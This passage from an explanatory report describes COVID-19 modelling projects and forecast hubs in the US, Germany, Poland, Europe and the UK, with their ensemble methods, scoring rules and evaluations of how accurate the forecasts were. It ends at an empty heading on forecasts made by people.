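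Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in the strict scenario and two-thirds in the looser one:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious;
- how well social distancing reduced contacts;
- the delay before people with symptoms isolated.

Two of these describe human behaviour and public policy, so better data about the virus alone would not have removed most of the uncertainty.

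Even with all this variation, the simulated deaths did not match the real ones well. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The team had fixed R at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other, and Rice and colleagues' results suggest that both values were too low. The amount of variation also depends on ranges the researchers chose, in some cases 20% either side of the usual value. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a single number from CovidSim was misleading than of how wide the range should have been.

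### Five ways to share the work

Imperial made its code and input files public. Other projects released different parts of their work, and projects varied in what they kept up to date.

| Project | What it updated | Who did the updating | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins data repository | Counts of cases and deaths | A research centre at Johns Hopkins University | Daily |
| Covasim | The code of a model for others to use | The Institute for Disease Modeling and its partners | As they revised the model |
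| CoDatMo | A collection of models in one programming language | Research groups that contributed models | As groups contributed |
| EpiGraphHub | Swiss data and hospital forecasts | A program built by researchers in Geneva and Rio de Janeiro | Daily, later weekly |
| CovidVisualized | Graphs of five teams' latest projections | Farshad Pourmalek in Vancouver | With certain releases in 2021, every Friday from 2022 |

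With the Johns Hopkins repository, many teams no longer had to collect counts from each health agency. Gu and Los Alamos used its figures in their forecasts. But an error or a change of definition in a shared source can reach all of its users on the same day.

Covasim, the model that Houdroge and colleagues used for their projections of 72 places, came with documentation, tutorials and a web application. Its developers designed it for reuse and built in each country's age structure and household sizes. Most analyses run on an ordinary laptop. Researchers and health officials have used it in more than a dozen countries.

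Users still had to fit the model to local data. By default, it gives each contact with an infectious person a 1.6% chance of passing on the virus, a value based on data from Washington and Oregon. With 20 contacts a day, infections double roughly every four to six days. The developers warned that the value was too low for New York City and possibly too high for India's first wave. Anyone who ran the model for either place without changing the value could have got a projection that looked current but had the wrong growth rate. Houdroge and colleagues' results also show that projections from a well-documented model can still be wrong if its users guess wrong about policy.

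CoDatMo tried to make models easier to compare and extend by collecting versions written in Stan, a programming language for statistical models. Some models were in Stan from the start, and contributors rewrote others. Moore, Rosato and Maskell had contributed an earlier version of the model they describe in *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules* (2022). The model described there combines deaths and hospital admissions with calls about COVID-19 symptoms to the British health service's telephone line.

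A group in Brazil built a simpler related model, and the UK Health Security Agency used a more sophisticated version of the Liverpool team's model for weekly estimates of R and growth in British regions. The agency still had to run its version every week, because the collection itself did not produce those updates. Rewriting a model also creates work, because someone has to confirm that the new version gives the same results as the old one, as Eglen and others did for CovidSim.

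### An automated forecast in Switzerland

EpiGraphHub came closest to a forecast that updates automatically. Coelho, Araújo and Keiser (2022), in *COVID-19 in Switzerland real-time epidemiological analyses powered by EpiGraphHub*, describe a program that collected new figures from the Federal Office of Public Health and made a new forecast within minutes. For each canton, it predicted daily hospital admissions for the next 14 days from the previous 14 days of cases, admissions, tests and intensive-care patients. It also used data from cantons with similar epidemics, which the team found by shifting pairs of case curves by up to 30 days in either direction and looking for the best match. If cases in one canton usually rose a week before cases in another, the first canton's figures could give early warning of a rise in the second.

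The team's accuracy figures are mixed, although it called the accuracy "quite good". It divided the average error by the highest value in the period and reported this ratio for three of the 26 cantons. For live forecasts, the ratio was 0.13 in Geneva, 0.56 in Zurich and 1.04 in Bern. Taken literally, the average error in Bern was larger than the highest daily number of admissions. The team also reports that the results helped with planning for hospital beds, but it does not describe a particular decision.

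Automating the daily report saved labour, but people still had to maintain the model. Coelho and colleagues recommend regrouping the cantons regularly, because the best predictors change as the epidemic does. The program could not correct for late reports, since the public data did not include the dates when patients fell ill. The daily updates ended when the health office moved to weekly data.

### Compiling other teams' results

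In *CovidVisualized* (2022), Pourmalek, who led the review of Iranian studies, describes collecting the latest results of five models that covered every country and were still releasing updates in 2021. He did not rerun the models. The MIT and USC teams updated their models daily, Los Alamos every three or four days, IHME almost weekly and Imperial about every two weeks.

In 2021, he refreshed all five whenever IHME or Imperial published a new release. Both teams published less often after the Omicron variant spread, so in 2022 he switched to a fixed day each week. He published graphs for the world, Canada and Iran as an early warning. If at least one model predicted a rise in the next one to three months, officials could consider stronger measures. Requiring only one of the five models to predict a rise makes officials less likely to miss a surge, but it also produces more false alarms.

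One person could do the job because he worked with finished results, but he depended on the five teams. If one of them stopped, he could keep showing its last projection, which would go stale, or remove it. He wrote about 99% of his code for Stata, a commercial program, and acknowledged that free software would have made the work easier for others to adapt and automate.

CovidVisualized kept its earlier updates, and a related website, covidcompare, showed models' past forecasts and their accuracy. With such archives, anyone who takes over a model can run it on the data that were available on an old forecast date and compare the result with the archived forecast from that day. If the two differ, the new team has probably missed a setting or a manual adjustment. The small number of models that qualified for the comparison of international forecasts suggests that few teams made this check possible.

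### Who continues the work

None of these projects took over a forecast that its authors had abandoned. The closest examples are new services built on existing code. Covid Act Now, an American non-profit, launched in April 2020 with an SEIR model based on open-source code by Alison Hill of Johns Hopkins University. The UK Health Security Agency's weekly estimates were also built on existing code. Both organisations had their own reasons to keep producing results, whereas a volunteer who finds an old program online may not.

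Even with the code running, the Edinburgh team had to choose R, the starting number of deaths and the date when restrictions would end before they could project a second wave. They assumed that the main measures would last 91 days, but the real ones lasted longer. By the time their paper came out, the government had moved to local restrictions, and the team warned that CovidSim could not reliably predict which town would have an outbreak. Anyone continuing their projections would have had to make all of these choices again every few weeks.

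CovidSim's licence allowed anyone to do so, but its developers offered no support. In May 2023 its latest numbered release was still 0.15.0, which had been available since at least April 2021. When Gu stopped forecasting, people who relied on his forecasts had an easier option, because the US Forecast Hub was already collecting forecasts from dozens of other teams.

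## Collecting many teams' forecasts every week

Every week, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected the teams' newest predictions in one format, stored them publicly and combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. Each team still had to update its own model, but the ensemble could continue if one team stopped.

Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst founded the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in March 2020 and opened it in early April in partnership with the CDC. According to the Hub, the lab had worked with the CDC on its seasonal influenza forecasting challenges since 2015. The CDC had made the lab one of two national centres for influenza forecasting in September 2019.

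When the Hub was starting out, Medical Xpress' *Team develops COVID-19 forecast hub* (2020), a university announcement from 18 April, listed only nine models from five teams: IHME, Columbia University, Northeastern University, Imperial College London and Los Alamos. Reich said the lab was replicating its influenza system, although COVID-19 forecasters lacked the 20 years of surveillance data available for influenza. He argued that no single model was good enough to drive policy. Some were probably too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so "the reality is likely in the middle."

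### A week at the US Hub

Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, describe the Hub's rules. A forecast went through four steps each week:

1. A team ran its model and uploaded a file of predictions to a public repository on GitHub. The deadline was 6 p.m. on Monday.
2. A program checked the file. It rejected files with wrong dates, negative numbers or probability levels that the Hub did not use.
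3. After the deadline, Hub staff combined the eligible forecasts into the ensemble.
4. On Tuesday morning, the Hub published the ensemble on its website and passed all the forecasts to the CDC, which put weekly summaries on its own site.

In the first month, Hub staff downloaded many forecasts that teams had already put online and converted them to the common format. From May 2020, every team had to submit its own file.

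Each row of a file held one prediction in seven columns. The table shows a made-up example.

| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast date | 12 October 2020 |
| Target | New deaths, one week ahead |
| End of the target week | 17 October 2020 |
| Location | United States |
| Type | Quantile |
| Quantile | 0.975 |
| Value | 6,500 |

A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding. In this row, the team gives a 97.5% probability that the country will report at most 6,500 deaths between Sunday 11 and Saturday 17 October. Another row, for the 0.025 quantile, would give the lower end of the 95% prediction interval. A full forecast of deaths had 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99. Forecasts of cases had only seven, because teams could also submit them for more than 3,000 counties, and 23 for each would have made the files too large.

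The ensemble began forecasting cumulative deaths in April 2020, weekly deaths in June, weekly cases in July and daily hospital admissions in December. Teams could submit predictions of deaths up to 20 weeks ahead, but the ensemble's forecasts extended only four weeks ahead. CDC staff chose that limit because they thought longer-range forecasts of deaths and cases would be too inaccurate for health officials to use.

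The weekly schedule limited how old a forecast could get. A forecast made on Monday 12 October was eight days old when the next ensemble came out on 20 October. Journal papers, by contrast, often took months to appear.

A team that publishes forecasts only on its own website can replace a bad one after the deaths are reported, and readers may never notice. The Hub's archive addressed this by recording when each file arrived and keeping the old version if the team later corrected it. The Hub also kept dated copies of the case and death counts, so evaluators could see what data the teams had at the time. From February 2021, staff marked the exact version of the repository used for each week's ensemble. For many teams, the Hub was the only public record of their forecasts.

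Anyone could take part, whatever their background or method, so the Hub included Youyang Gu's forecasts as well as those of national laboratories. Each team had to describe its model briefly and choose a licence for its forecasts. The Hub did not store model code, so its staff could not rerun a model after its authors left.

The CDC's director occasionally used the forecasts in public briefings. The Hub also wrote weekly reports for the public and for state and local health departments, and the news site FiveThirtyEight showed a selection of the models.

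### Late, missing and implausible forecasts

A team had to submit its file within two days of the forecast date so that it could not wait to see what happened. The Hub accepted occasional late files until January 2021, then stopped accepting them if a team had missed the deadline or improved its method. It made two exceptions. A team that found a bug could send a corrected file if it confirmed it had used only data available at the time of the original. A new team could add older forecasts if it had public evidence of when it made them.

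If a team skipped a week, the Hub combined the forecasts it had. A team's forecast for a state counted towards the ensemble only if it included all the quantiles for all four weeks ahead, but the team did not need to cover every state. The number of models in the ensemble therefore varied by place and week.

The Hub never removed a forecast from its archive for having implausible numbers, but it did leave some out of the ensemble. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, report that from early May 2020 the Hub published lists of the forecasts that had failed its screening. Taylor and Taylor excluded those forecasts from their study but kept the ones the Hub had not assessed, because they could see no objective threshold for rejecting them.

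The Hub also had to prevent one team from being counted many times in the ensemble. Each team could name one primary model, and a further model entered the ensemble only if its method was substantially different. The Hub archived small variations on a team's primary model but left them out of the ensemble.

### Why the Hub changed from the mean to the median

Suppose five teams predict 4,000, 4,500, 5,000, 5,500 and 12,000 deaths next week. The mean is 6,200, and the median, the middle value, is 5,000. The mean is higher than four of the five predictions because one team's prediction is far above the others. If a software error had turned that team's 12,000 into 120,000, the mean would be 27,800, but the median would still be 5,000.

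The Hub combined each quantile separately, for every place and every week ahead. The table adds invented 95% intervals to the example.

| Team | 2.5% quantile | 50% quantile | 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,800 | 4,000 | 5,600 |
| B | 3,900 | 4,500 | 5,200 |
| C | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| D | 4,600 | 5,500 | 6,500 |
| E | 9,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Mean ensemble | 4,760 | 6,200 | 8,060 |
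| Median ensemble | 3,900 | 5,000 | 6,500 |

The median ensemble takes its lower limit from Team B, its central forecast from Team C and its upper limit from Team D.

The Hub used the mean up to 21 July 2020 and the median from 28 July, according to *The COVID-19 Forecast Hub* (Ray, 2020). It switched because teams occasionally submitted extreme forecasts. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) attributes these to software errors, wrong assumptions and models that reacted badly to odd data.

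The Ohio data available on 15 February 2021 contained a large spike in deaths. Within a week, the data providers had spread those deaths over earlier dates. Some models had treated the spike as real, and the teams' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude, so a mean ensemble would have failed badly that week.

In most weeks the mean and the median did about equally well, so the median's main advantage was protection against rare, very large errors. Taylor and Taylor analyzed forecasts up to August 2020 and also found that no method was best everywhere. The mean did well in the states with the most deaths, while the median and similar methods did better in the others.

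One drawback of the median is that it gives little weight to an extreme forecast, even when that forecast is right. If only Team E has noticed a new wave, and 12,000 people do die, the median is further from the truth than the mean. Ray and colleagues found that sometimes only one or two models predicted a period of exponential growth, so they were wary of a program that would automatically remove extreme forecasts.

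The other drawback is that the ensemble's interval poorly reflects disagreement between teams. The central forecasts in the example run from 4,000 to 12,000, but the median ensemble's 95% interval is only 2,600 deaths wide, narrower than those of three of the five teams. Treating each team's whole forecast as one possibility among five would give a wider interval when teams disagree. It would also let extreme forecasts influence the ensemble again, so the Hub would have needed a reliable way to screen them.

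### Giving accurate teams more weight

An ensemble can also give more weight to the teams that have recently been most accurate. This was difficult in 2020 because few teams had comparable records. Of the 36 teams in Taylor and Taylor's study, only two had usable forecasts for the whole country and every state throughout the period they compared.

Ray and colleagues tested a formula for the weights:

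weight of a model = exp(−θ × its error) ÷ the sum of exp(−θ × error) over all models

Here a model's error is its recent weighted interval score relative to the baseline model, so a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. The number θ sets how strongly accuracy affects the weights. If θ is 0, all models have equal weight. If θ is 2 and three models have errors of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, their weights are 51%, 34% and 15%. The team set θ each week to the value that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks, and included only the ten best models.

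For deaths, a few models were consistently good, and the weighted median beat the unweighted one in nearly every week, but for cases the weights often changed too late. In July 2021, the Karlen-pypm model was the only one in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. The formula raised its weight, but the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade and was the worst in the Hub a few weeks later. Much the same happened to another model during the Omicron wave of January 2022.

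Ray and colleagues think the difference arises because rising cases are an early sign of rising deaths, while there is no equally good early sign of rising cases. Models with a good record on deaths had often learned to predict turning points, whereas those with a good record on cases had often just extended the recent trend, which fails when the trend changes.

The Hub adopted the method cautiously. It began producing a weighted ensemble alongside the ordinary one on 1 February 2021, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, and made it the official forecast for deaths that November. From January 2022 it capped each model's weight at 30%.

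### Hubs in Germany, Poland and the rest of Europe

In June 2020, researchers in Germany launched a similar hub for Germany and Poland, in close contact with the American team. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) explains the hub's rules and reports on its forecasts from January to March 2021. Fourteen teams ran 15 models in that period, 13 of which had also been in the study's first round.

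On 8 October 2020, before that first round, the German researchers publicly registered a protocol that set out how they would score the forecasts and named the median as their main way of combining them. This meant they could not try several ensembles and then present the one that happened to score best. The US Hub changed its method as it learned what worked. That probably improved its forecasts, but anyone judging its ensemble has to know which method it used each week.

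Teams used data up to Monday and had until 3 p.m. on Tuesday to submit. Some already published forecasts on their own websites, and the Hub copied these with scripts. Staff occasionally excluded a highly implausible forecast by hand and recorded each exclusion publicly. They also tried weighting models by recent accuracy, but the weights fluctuated widely and brought no clear benefit.

In April 2021 most of this hub's work moved into the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which had begun collecting forecasts on 8 March. The ECDC, the EU's public health agency, funded and used the European hub. In its first year, it received forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*). Some of those countries had little capacity to make their own forecasts.

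The European Hub started with the mean and changed to the median on 26 July 2021, almost exactly a year after the US Hub and for a similar reason. A few highly anomalous forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. Weighting by past accuracy worked worse in Europe than in the United States. About half the models covered only a few countries, so an ensemble of the ten best models might have only a handful of forecasts for any one country.

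European teams had to submit their forecasts by 11.59 p.m. GMT on Monday, and the weeks they were forecasting ended on Saturday. As *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* notes, forecasts labelled one to four weeks ahead therefore reached only 5, 12, 19 and 26 days ahead. Forecasts that US teams made on a Monday reached the same number of days ahead.

### Britain's combined estimate of R

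British government advisers also pooled the work of many teams, but their best-known product was a nowcast of R rather than a forecast. Several university groups and Public Health England sent estimates to the SPI-M-O modelling group, whose members compared them and agreed on a range. The Government Office for Science began publishing these ranges on 15 May 2020, in *Government publishes latest R number*, and promised weekly updates. On 22 May the UK range was 0.7 to 1.0.

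The table compares this system with the three hubs.

| | US Hub | German and Polish Hub | European Hub | UK combined R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2020 | June 2020 | March 2021 | May 2020 (first publication) |
| Product | Forecasts of deaths, cases and hospital admissions | Forecasts of deaths and cases | Forecasts of deaths and cases | Estimate of R |
| Weekly timetable | Submission by Monday, publication on Tuesday | Submission by Tuesday | Submission by Monday | Publication on Friday |
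| Combination | Mean, then median from July 2020 | Median | Mean, then median from July 2021 | Average with equal weights, reviewed by experts |
| Main users | CDC and the public | Researchers and the public | ECDC and the public | UK government and the public |

Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*, set out the calculation. With k models, the two main equations are:

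combined R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) ÷ k

variance = [(s₁² + τ²) + (s₂² + τ²) + … + (sₖ² + τ²)] ÷ k²

R₁ is the first model's central estimate, and s₁ is the standard error of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. τ² measures how much the models' estimates differ beyond what their standard errors explain. The square root of the variance gives the width of the combined range.

Maishman and colleagues work through an example from an unnamed part of the UK. Eleven models' estimates of R ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, with an average of 0.80. Their stated uncertainty varied widely, with one model's 90% range running from 0.79 to 0.80 and another's from 0.44 to 1.14.

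Statisticians who combine medical trials usually give more weight to the more precise results. Weighting by precision alone would have given the first of those two models about 7,000 times the weight of the second. The usual method adds τ² to every model's variance, which makes the gap much smaller but still favours models with narrow ranges. A range may be narrow only because the modellers left out some sources of uncertainty, so Maishman and colleagues weighted every model equally. In this example, equal weighting hardly changed the central estimate, which would otherwise have been 0.81, but it widened the range.

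The government then rounded both limits to one decimal place, the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For example, a calculated range of 0.76 to 0.84 became 0.7 to 0.9.

Human judgment had a larger role in this system than in the US Hub. The government's methodology document, *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate* (2021), describes a review on the Tuesday before publication, when statisticians asked modellers about unusual estimates. The modellers could rerun their models or ask to withdraw an estimate. Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, add that the group excluded a model only if it contained a clear error or its behaviour made no epidemiological sense. They consider the weekly discussion of why models differed as useful as the combined number. Outsiders cannot reproduce that discussion the way they can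 recalculate the US ensemble from the public files.

The figure came out every Friday at 1.30 p.m. until April 2022 and fortnightly after that, according to the *Reproduction number R and growth rate statement of voluntary compliance*. But it could already be out of date when it was published, because many of the models relied on hospital admissions and deaths, which lag two to three weeks behind changes in transmission. An official notice, *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value*, warned of early signs of an increase that the published estimates did not yet show.

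*Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* found that a simple calculation from case counts gave values of R compatible with the official ones published 16 days later. Approval took up part of that delay, and ministers' advisers saw the consensus before the public did. Until 26 March 2021, groups also submitted their most recent estimates, which could refer to different dates. After that, all groups estimated R for the same date, although a four-week comparison found that the change made little or no difference to the result.

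### Limits of weekly pooling

With an R of 3 and a five-day generation interval, daily infections multiply by about 4.7 in a week. Growth that fast in March 2020 would have made even a good Tuesday forecast badly out of date before the next one. After the spring, R was usually much closer to 1, so weekly forecasts were usually adequate.

Combining models helps most when their errors differ. The UK formula narrows the combined range as more models join, which is reasonable only if each model adds independent evidence. But groups at Bristol and Exeter and at Lancaster used the same method of estimating R, according to *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*. From June 2020 another team submitted three estimates, made by applying one method to cases, hospital admissions and deaths, as it explains in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*. These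 estimates often differed, so they added some new information, but they were not as independent as estimates from three separate teams would be.

The US Hub had the same difficulty. It encouraged teams to use the Johns Hopkins counts, which also served as the official outcomes. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles did not account for closely similar models. A median does not protect against a mistake that most teams share, because if three of five teams make the same error, the middle forecast will be one of theirs.

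In Germany in February 2021, total cases were falling, but the more contagious Alpha variant was spreading and would soon reverse the trend. Newspapers were already discussing that possibility. Only two of the teams forecasting for Germany built a second variant into their models, starting on 1 March, after cases had begun to rise. Most other teams' forecasts, and therefore the ensemble, changed only once the rise was visible in the counts. The one model that predicted a turn on 15 February had already predicted several that never came, so giving it more weight would not have been an obvious choice at the time.

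Poland's peak that spring is a clearer case of correct forecasts being outweighed in the ensemble. Two Polish teams expected the government to tighten its rules on 27 March and correctly predicted that cases would start to fall. Most of the other models predicted further growth, so the ensemble did too. The ensemble also combined forecasts based on different assumptions about policy. Users could not tell which policy the combined forecast assumed, and they could not adjust it themselves if the government changed its plans.

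Pooling forecasts reduced dependence on any one team. In a typical week between April 2020 and May 2022, 37 primary models predicted weekly deaths for the US Hub, and losing one would hardly have changed the median. Weighted ensembles were more vulnerable to losing a model. When the most heavily used model for US cases stopped in June 2021, the weights shifted to Karlen-pypm, just before that model performed erratically in the Delta wave.

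The ensemble created a new dependence on central staff, because even if dozens of teams sent their files on time, someone still had to maintain the checks, fix the data and run the combination every Monday. The US Hub relied on a small group of faculty, postdoctoral researchers and students. In Britain, academics had volunteered much of their own time to produce the weekly estimate of R. In July 2021 the government transferred this work to its new health agency so that many of them could return to their usual research, as *UK Health Security Agency to take on the modelling* announced. The agency kept an almost identical process, and the university groups continued to contribute models.

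## Checking whether updated forecasts were accurate

The hubs' archives let researchers check whether forecasts stayed accurate as teams updated them each week. Teams had submitted these forecasts before the outcomes were known, so later revisions to the data could not affect them. With weekly updates, forecasts of deaths were fairly reliable, but forecasts of cases often failed when officials most needed them, as the epidemic sped up or changed direction.

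### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

The simplest check on prediction intervals is their coverage:

coverage = number of outcomes inside the intervals ÷ number of outcomes

A team could get 100% coverage by always predicting between zero and a million deaths, which would help nobody.

The interval score therefore also charges for width. For an interval from l to u:

interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, if the outcome falls outside)

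Here α is the probability the team assigns to outcomes outside its interval, and a lower score is better. An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so the score rises by 10 points for each death by which the outcome misses the interval. Suppose 700 people die. An 80% interval of 400 to 600 scores 200 + 10 × 100 = 1,200. An interval of 300 to 800 contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 500.

With a multiplier of 10, a team can expect its best score when it reports the interval it believes, and a worse one if it pretends to be more certain than it is. Raising the upper limit by one death adds 1 point for width but saves 10 points whenever the outcome is higher still. The change improves the expected score as long as the team thinks the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 10, which is the chance an 80% interval should leave above its upper limit.

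The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the central forecast, m. For K intervals and an outcome y:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁ ÷ 2) × IS₁ + … + (αₖ ÷ 2) × ISₖ] ÷ (K + ½)

IS₁ is the interval score of the first interval, and α₁ is its α. The US Hub's 23 quantiles for deaths gave 11 intervals and a median, but the table uses only one 80% interval and a central forecast of 500.

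| 80% interval | Interval score if 550 die | WIS if 550 die | Interval score if 700 die | WIS if 700 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 600 | 200 | 30 | 1,200 | 147 |
| 300 to 800 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 100 |

If two forecasts have the same central number, the one with the narrower interval scores better if 550 people die, because it was precise and correct, but worse if 700 die.

### Why scores need a baseline

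WIS tends to be higher when there are more deaths, so a score of 50 could be excellent for Texas in January and terrible for Vermont in June. Evaluators therefore compare each model with a simple baseline. The US Hub's baseline used the latest week's count as its central forecast for each of the next four weeks and based the width of its intervals on past weekly changes.

Relative WIS is a model's error divided by the baseline's. Teams skipped different weeks and places, and some weeks were much harder to predict than others. The evaluators adjusted for this by comparing models on the forecasts they had in common.

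A baseline also shows whether an improved forecast is any good. Suppose that a month ago a team predicted 1,000 deaths for this week, and last week, when the latest weekly count was 720, it lowered the forecast to 850. If 700 people die, the update has halved the team's error from 300 to 150, but a baseline that repeated the latest count would have missed by only 20.

### Forecasts of deaths in the United States

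The US Hub's researchers first checked 2,512 ensemble forecasts of cumulative deaths, made between 27 April and 20 July 2020. The 95% intervals contained 87% to 90% of outcomes. Rounding the limits outwards to whole numbers raised this to between 92% and 96%, largely because many intervals had lower limits just above zero in places that then reported no new deaths. The check mostly covered the decline of the spring wave and did not compare the forecasts with a baseline.

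Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) ran a longer and harder test in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. They scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and included a model only if its team had submitted complete forecasts in at least 47 of those weeks. The results therefore describe teams that kept forecasting, and exclude Youyang Gu, who stopped too early to qualify.

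Of the 27 models compared with the baseline, 18 had a lower error, though three of those were better by 2% or less. The table shows some of the results for the 50 states.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| University of Massachusetts | 93% | 0.63 |
| Karlen-pypm | 86% | 0.64 |
| IHME | 59% | 0.79 |
| Los Alamos | 83% | 0.85 |
| MIT | 82% | 0.99 |
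| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA | 31% | 1.37 |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 87% | 3.17 |

IHME's intervals were still far too narrow, as Marchant and colleagues and Chin and colleagues had found in spring 2020, but its overall error was 21% below the baseline's. The London group's intervals had reasonable coverage, but its average error was by far the worst. A few enormous misses probably explain that average, since its individual forecasts ranked near the bottom less often than most models' did. Those misses would have had little effect on coverage, which doesn't depend on their size.

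The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, though it ranked first less often than any other model. This consistency suits a health department, which has to choose a forecast before it knows which team's will be most accurate that week. Many of the forecasters are among the paper's authors, but the forecasts and scoring code are public.

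The ensemble did less well when deaths were changing quickly. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During large waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

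Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on periods when the trend turned sharply. A model that predicts a sharp turn every week will look accurate if evaluators score only those periods.

### Did newer forecasts beat older ones?

A direct test compares two forecasts that the same team made for the same week. For the week ending 31 October 2020, for example, an evaluator could compare a team's four-week forecast from 5 October with its one-week forecast from 26 October. Instead, evaluators have mostly reported average errors by horizon, the number of weeks ahead being forecast. These averages are a reasonable substitute because they cover nearly the same weeks at each horizon.

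In the 79-week test, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, so replacing an old forecast with a new one cut the error by roughly 43% on average. The baseline's average WIS fell even more, by 49%, from 70.1 at four weeks to 35.8 at one week. The baseline does not model transmission, so its gain came from replacing an old count with a recent one. Much of the benefit of updating a real model may come from the same source, and these averages don't measure how much refitting added.

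The check of early ensemble forecasts is more direct because it used the same target weeks for every horizon. The average error in cumulative national deaths was about 2,400 at four weeks and 760 at one week. Cumulative totals make short horizons look better, however, because the newer forecast had only one week of new deaths left to predict. Divided by the number of weeks, the errors were about 600 and 760 deaths per week.

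There is even less evidence about individual updates. An average can hide many cases in which the new forecast was worse than the one it replaced, as happened with IHME's first release. Evidence is also limited at longer horizons. Only two teams consistently forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week.

The baseline was easier to beat at longer horizons. Eleven models beat it at one week and 19 at four weeks. All the models became less accurate as the horizon grew, but the baseline, which assumed that nothing would change, lost accuracy faster.

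### Forecasts of cases in the United States

Case forecasts did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, by Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), covers 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021, most of them for counties. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the country. The abstract's statement that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline is hard to reconcile with the count for states.

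*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of case models did no better than assuming constant cases, and a third did no better than extending a straight line. It also found no advantage for ensembles, whereas Lopez and colleagues found the Hub's ensemble to be among the most reliable forecasts. The studies may disagree because they used different measures. The first used percentage errors in the central forecast, which don't show whether a forecast's intervals reflected its uncertainty accurately.

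Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number, R, to label each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or low. Confident predictions of an increase were most common at peaks, when cases were about to stop rising. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than half of the observed case counts. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals.

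The baseline always predicts no change, yet it beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. Most teams had a better idea of the trend but were too sure of its speed, which worsened their WIS. One ensemble, LNQ-ens1, avoided this overconfidence, with coverage of at least 90% for the country, states and counties.

The forecasts more likely failed because the teams lacked an early sign of rising cases than because the data came late. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out weeks whose case counts the agencies had later revised. The lack of an early sign had also hampered the weighted ensembles.

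The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 after they repeatedly failed during surges. In the last set it posted, made as Omicron spread, the ensemble's 95% intervals missed the reported number of cases in most places at every horizon. These forecasts were only days old and came from a well-run weekly system, but weekly updating could not make up for a change that the models had not predicted.

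### Results from Europe and the rest of the world

European studies also found deaths easier to predict than cases. In the first round of the German and Polish study, which ran for ten weeks from October 2020, 13 teams submitted forecasts. The ensembles' prediction intervals had good coverage, but the ensembles did not clearly beat the best single models. Sherratt and colleagues, who evaluated the European Hub's first year, found a larger advantage for the ensemble, which scored better than 83% of the individual models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. Its case forecasts got worse with each additional week ahead, while its death forecasts stayed about equally good up to four weeks ahead.

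Many countries had no hub in 2020. Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, assessed the forecasts of deaths that their group at Imperial College London published weekly from 8 March to 29 November 2020. The assessment covered 81 countries. The group combined three simple models that needed only reported cases and deaths, so it could run them everywhere.

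One week ahead, the average error was 0.4 times the number of deaths reported, and the 95% intervals contained 89.4% of outcomes. At four weeks, the average error was 2.6 times the reported number. A few very large errors account for much of that average, especially in early 2020, when the model sometimes projected very large numbers of daily deaths. A more informative measure is the share of forecasts with an error smaller than the reported number, which fell from 91.1% at one week to 66.0% at four.

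Bhatia and colleagues also compared their one-week forecasts with a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the average of the last ten days. The table shows how often their forecast had the smaller error.

| State of the epidemic | Share of weeks in which Imperial's forecast won |
|---|---|
| Definitely growing | 74.4% |
| Definitely decreasing | 76.8% |
| Likely growing | 30.7% |
| Too uncertain to classify | 24.7% |

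These results look like the opposite of those for US cases, where teams did worst during growth. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since a ten-day average lags behind a growing epidemic and is then easy to beat. Deaths also followed infections by weeks, so a trend in deaths was more likely to last another week. When the trend was unclear, officials would usually have done better to assume no change.

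### Forecasts by people

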